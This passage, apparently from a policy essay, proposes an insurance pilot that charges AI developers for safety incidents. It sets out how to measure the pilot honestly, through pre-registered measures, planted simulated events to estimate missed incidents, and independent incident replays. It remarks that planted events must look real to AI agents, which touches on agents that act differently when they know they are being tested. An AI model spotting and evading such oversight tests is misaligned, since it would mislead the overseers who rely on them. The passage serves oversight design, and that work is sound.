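Charging for some events can change how often uncharged events occur. Better isolation might prevent both kinds, which would make the charge look less effective than it was. A developer might also move staff from uncharged problems to charged ones, which would make the charge look more effective than it was. The insurer should therefore track the total number of events as well as the difference between the two kinds.

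It should publish its measures before the pilot begins, including the rule for counting events, the adjustment for activity and the improvement that would count as success. If it chose among 20 unrelated measures after seeing the results, it would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that passed a 5 per cent significance test by luck.

The insurer's own examiners should count the events, and they need to know how many they miss. They could plant harmless simulated events and see what share the monitoring catches. If it catches half of them before the pilot and 80 per cent a year later, the true number of real events has probably fallen from about 20 to about 15, even though the number recorded has risen from 10 to 12. The planted events would have to look real to both staff and AI agents.

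Like Thomason and Pozzebon, examiners should also separate what a developer spends on safety from what it spends on making its record look better. The first includes isolation, monitoring and staff who can stop a dangerous test, and the second includes lawyers and the removal of awkward test tasks. Trout describes cyber insurers supplying lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that had been attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. A pilot should require developers to give such findings to their own engineers and to the insurer.

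Spending on safety can still be wasteful, so the pilot should also include independent replays of past incidents against each developer's current safeguards. The premium should not depend on these replays, or developers would start preparing for them. The results would help to explain a fall in charged events:

| Uncharged events | Replays | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Also fall | Improve | The developer became safer |
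| Stay the same | Stay the same | It suppressed or hid the charged events |
| Rise | Improve only for charged events | It neglected the risks that cost it nothing |

The charges have to be large enough for developers to notice. Otherwise, a failed pilot would show only that developers ignore small bills, as nuclear operators may do. Setting different charges for different kinds of event would show whether higher charges change behaviour more. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that SB 53 limits financial penalties to $1 million, so California could not run such a pilot under its present law.

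Participation should be compulsory, because a developer that expected a bad record would have good reason to insure itself instead of volunteering. Some AI companies have considered insuring themselves with investors' money, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

The insurer should also commit in advance to cutting the charge and requiring specific safeguards instead if charged events fall but the replays show no improvement.
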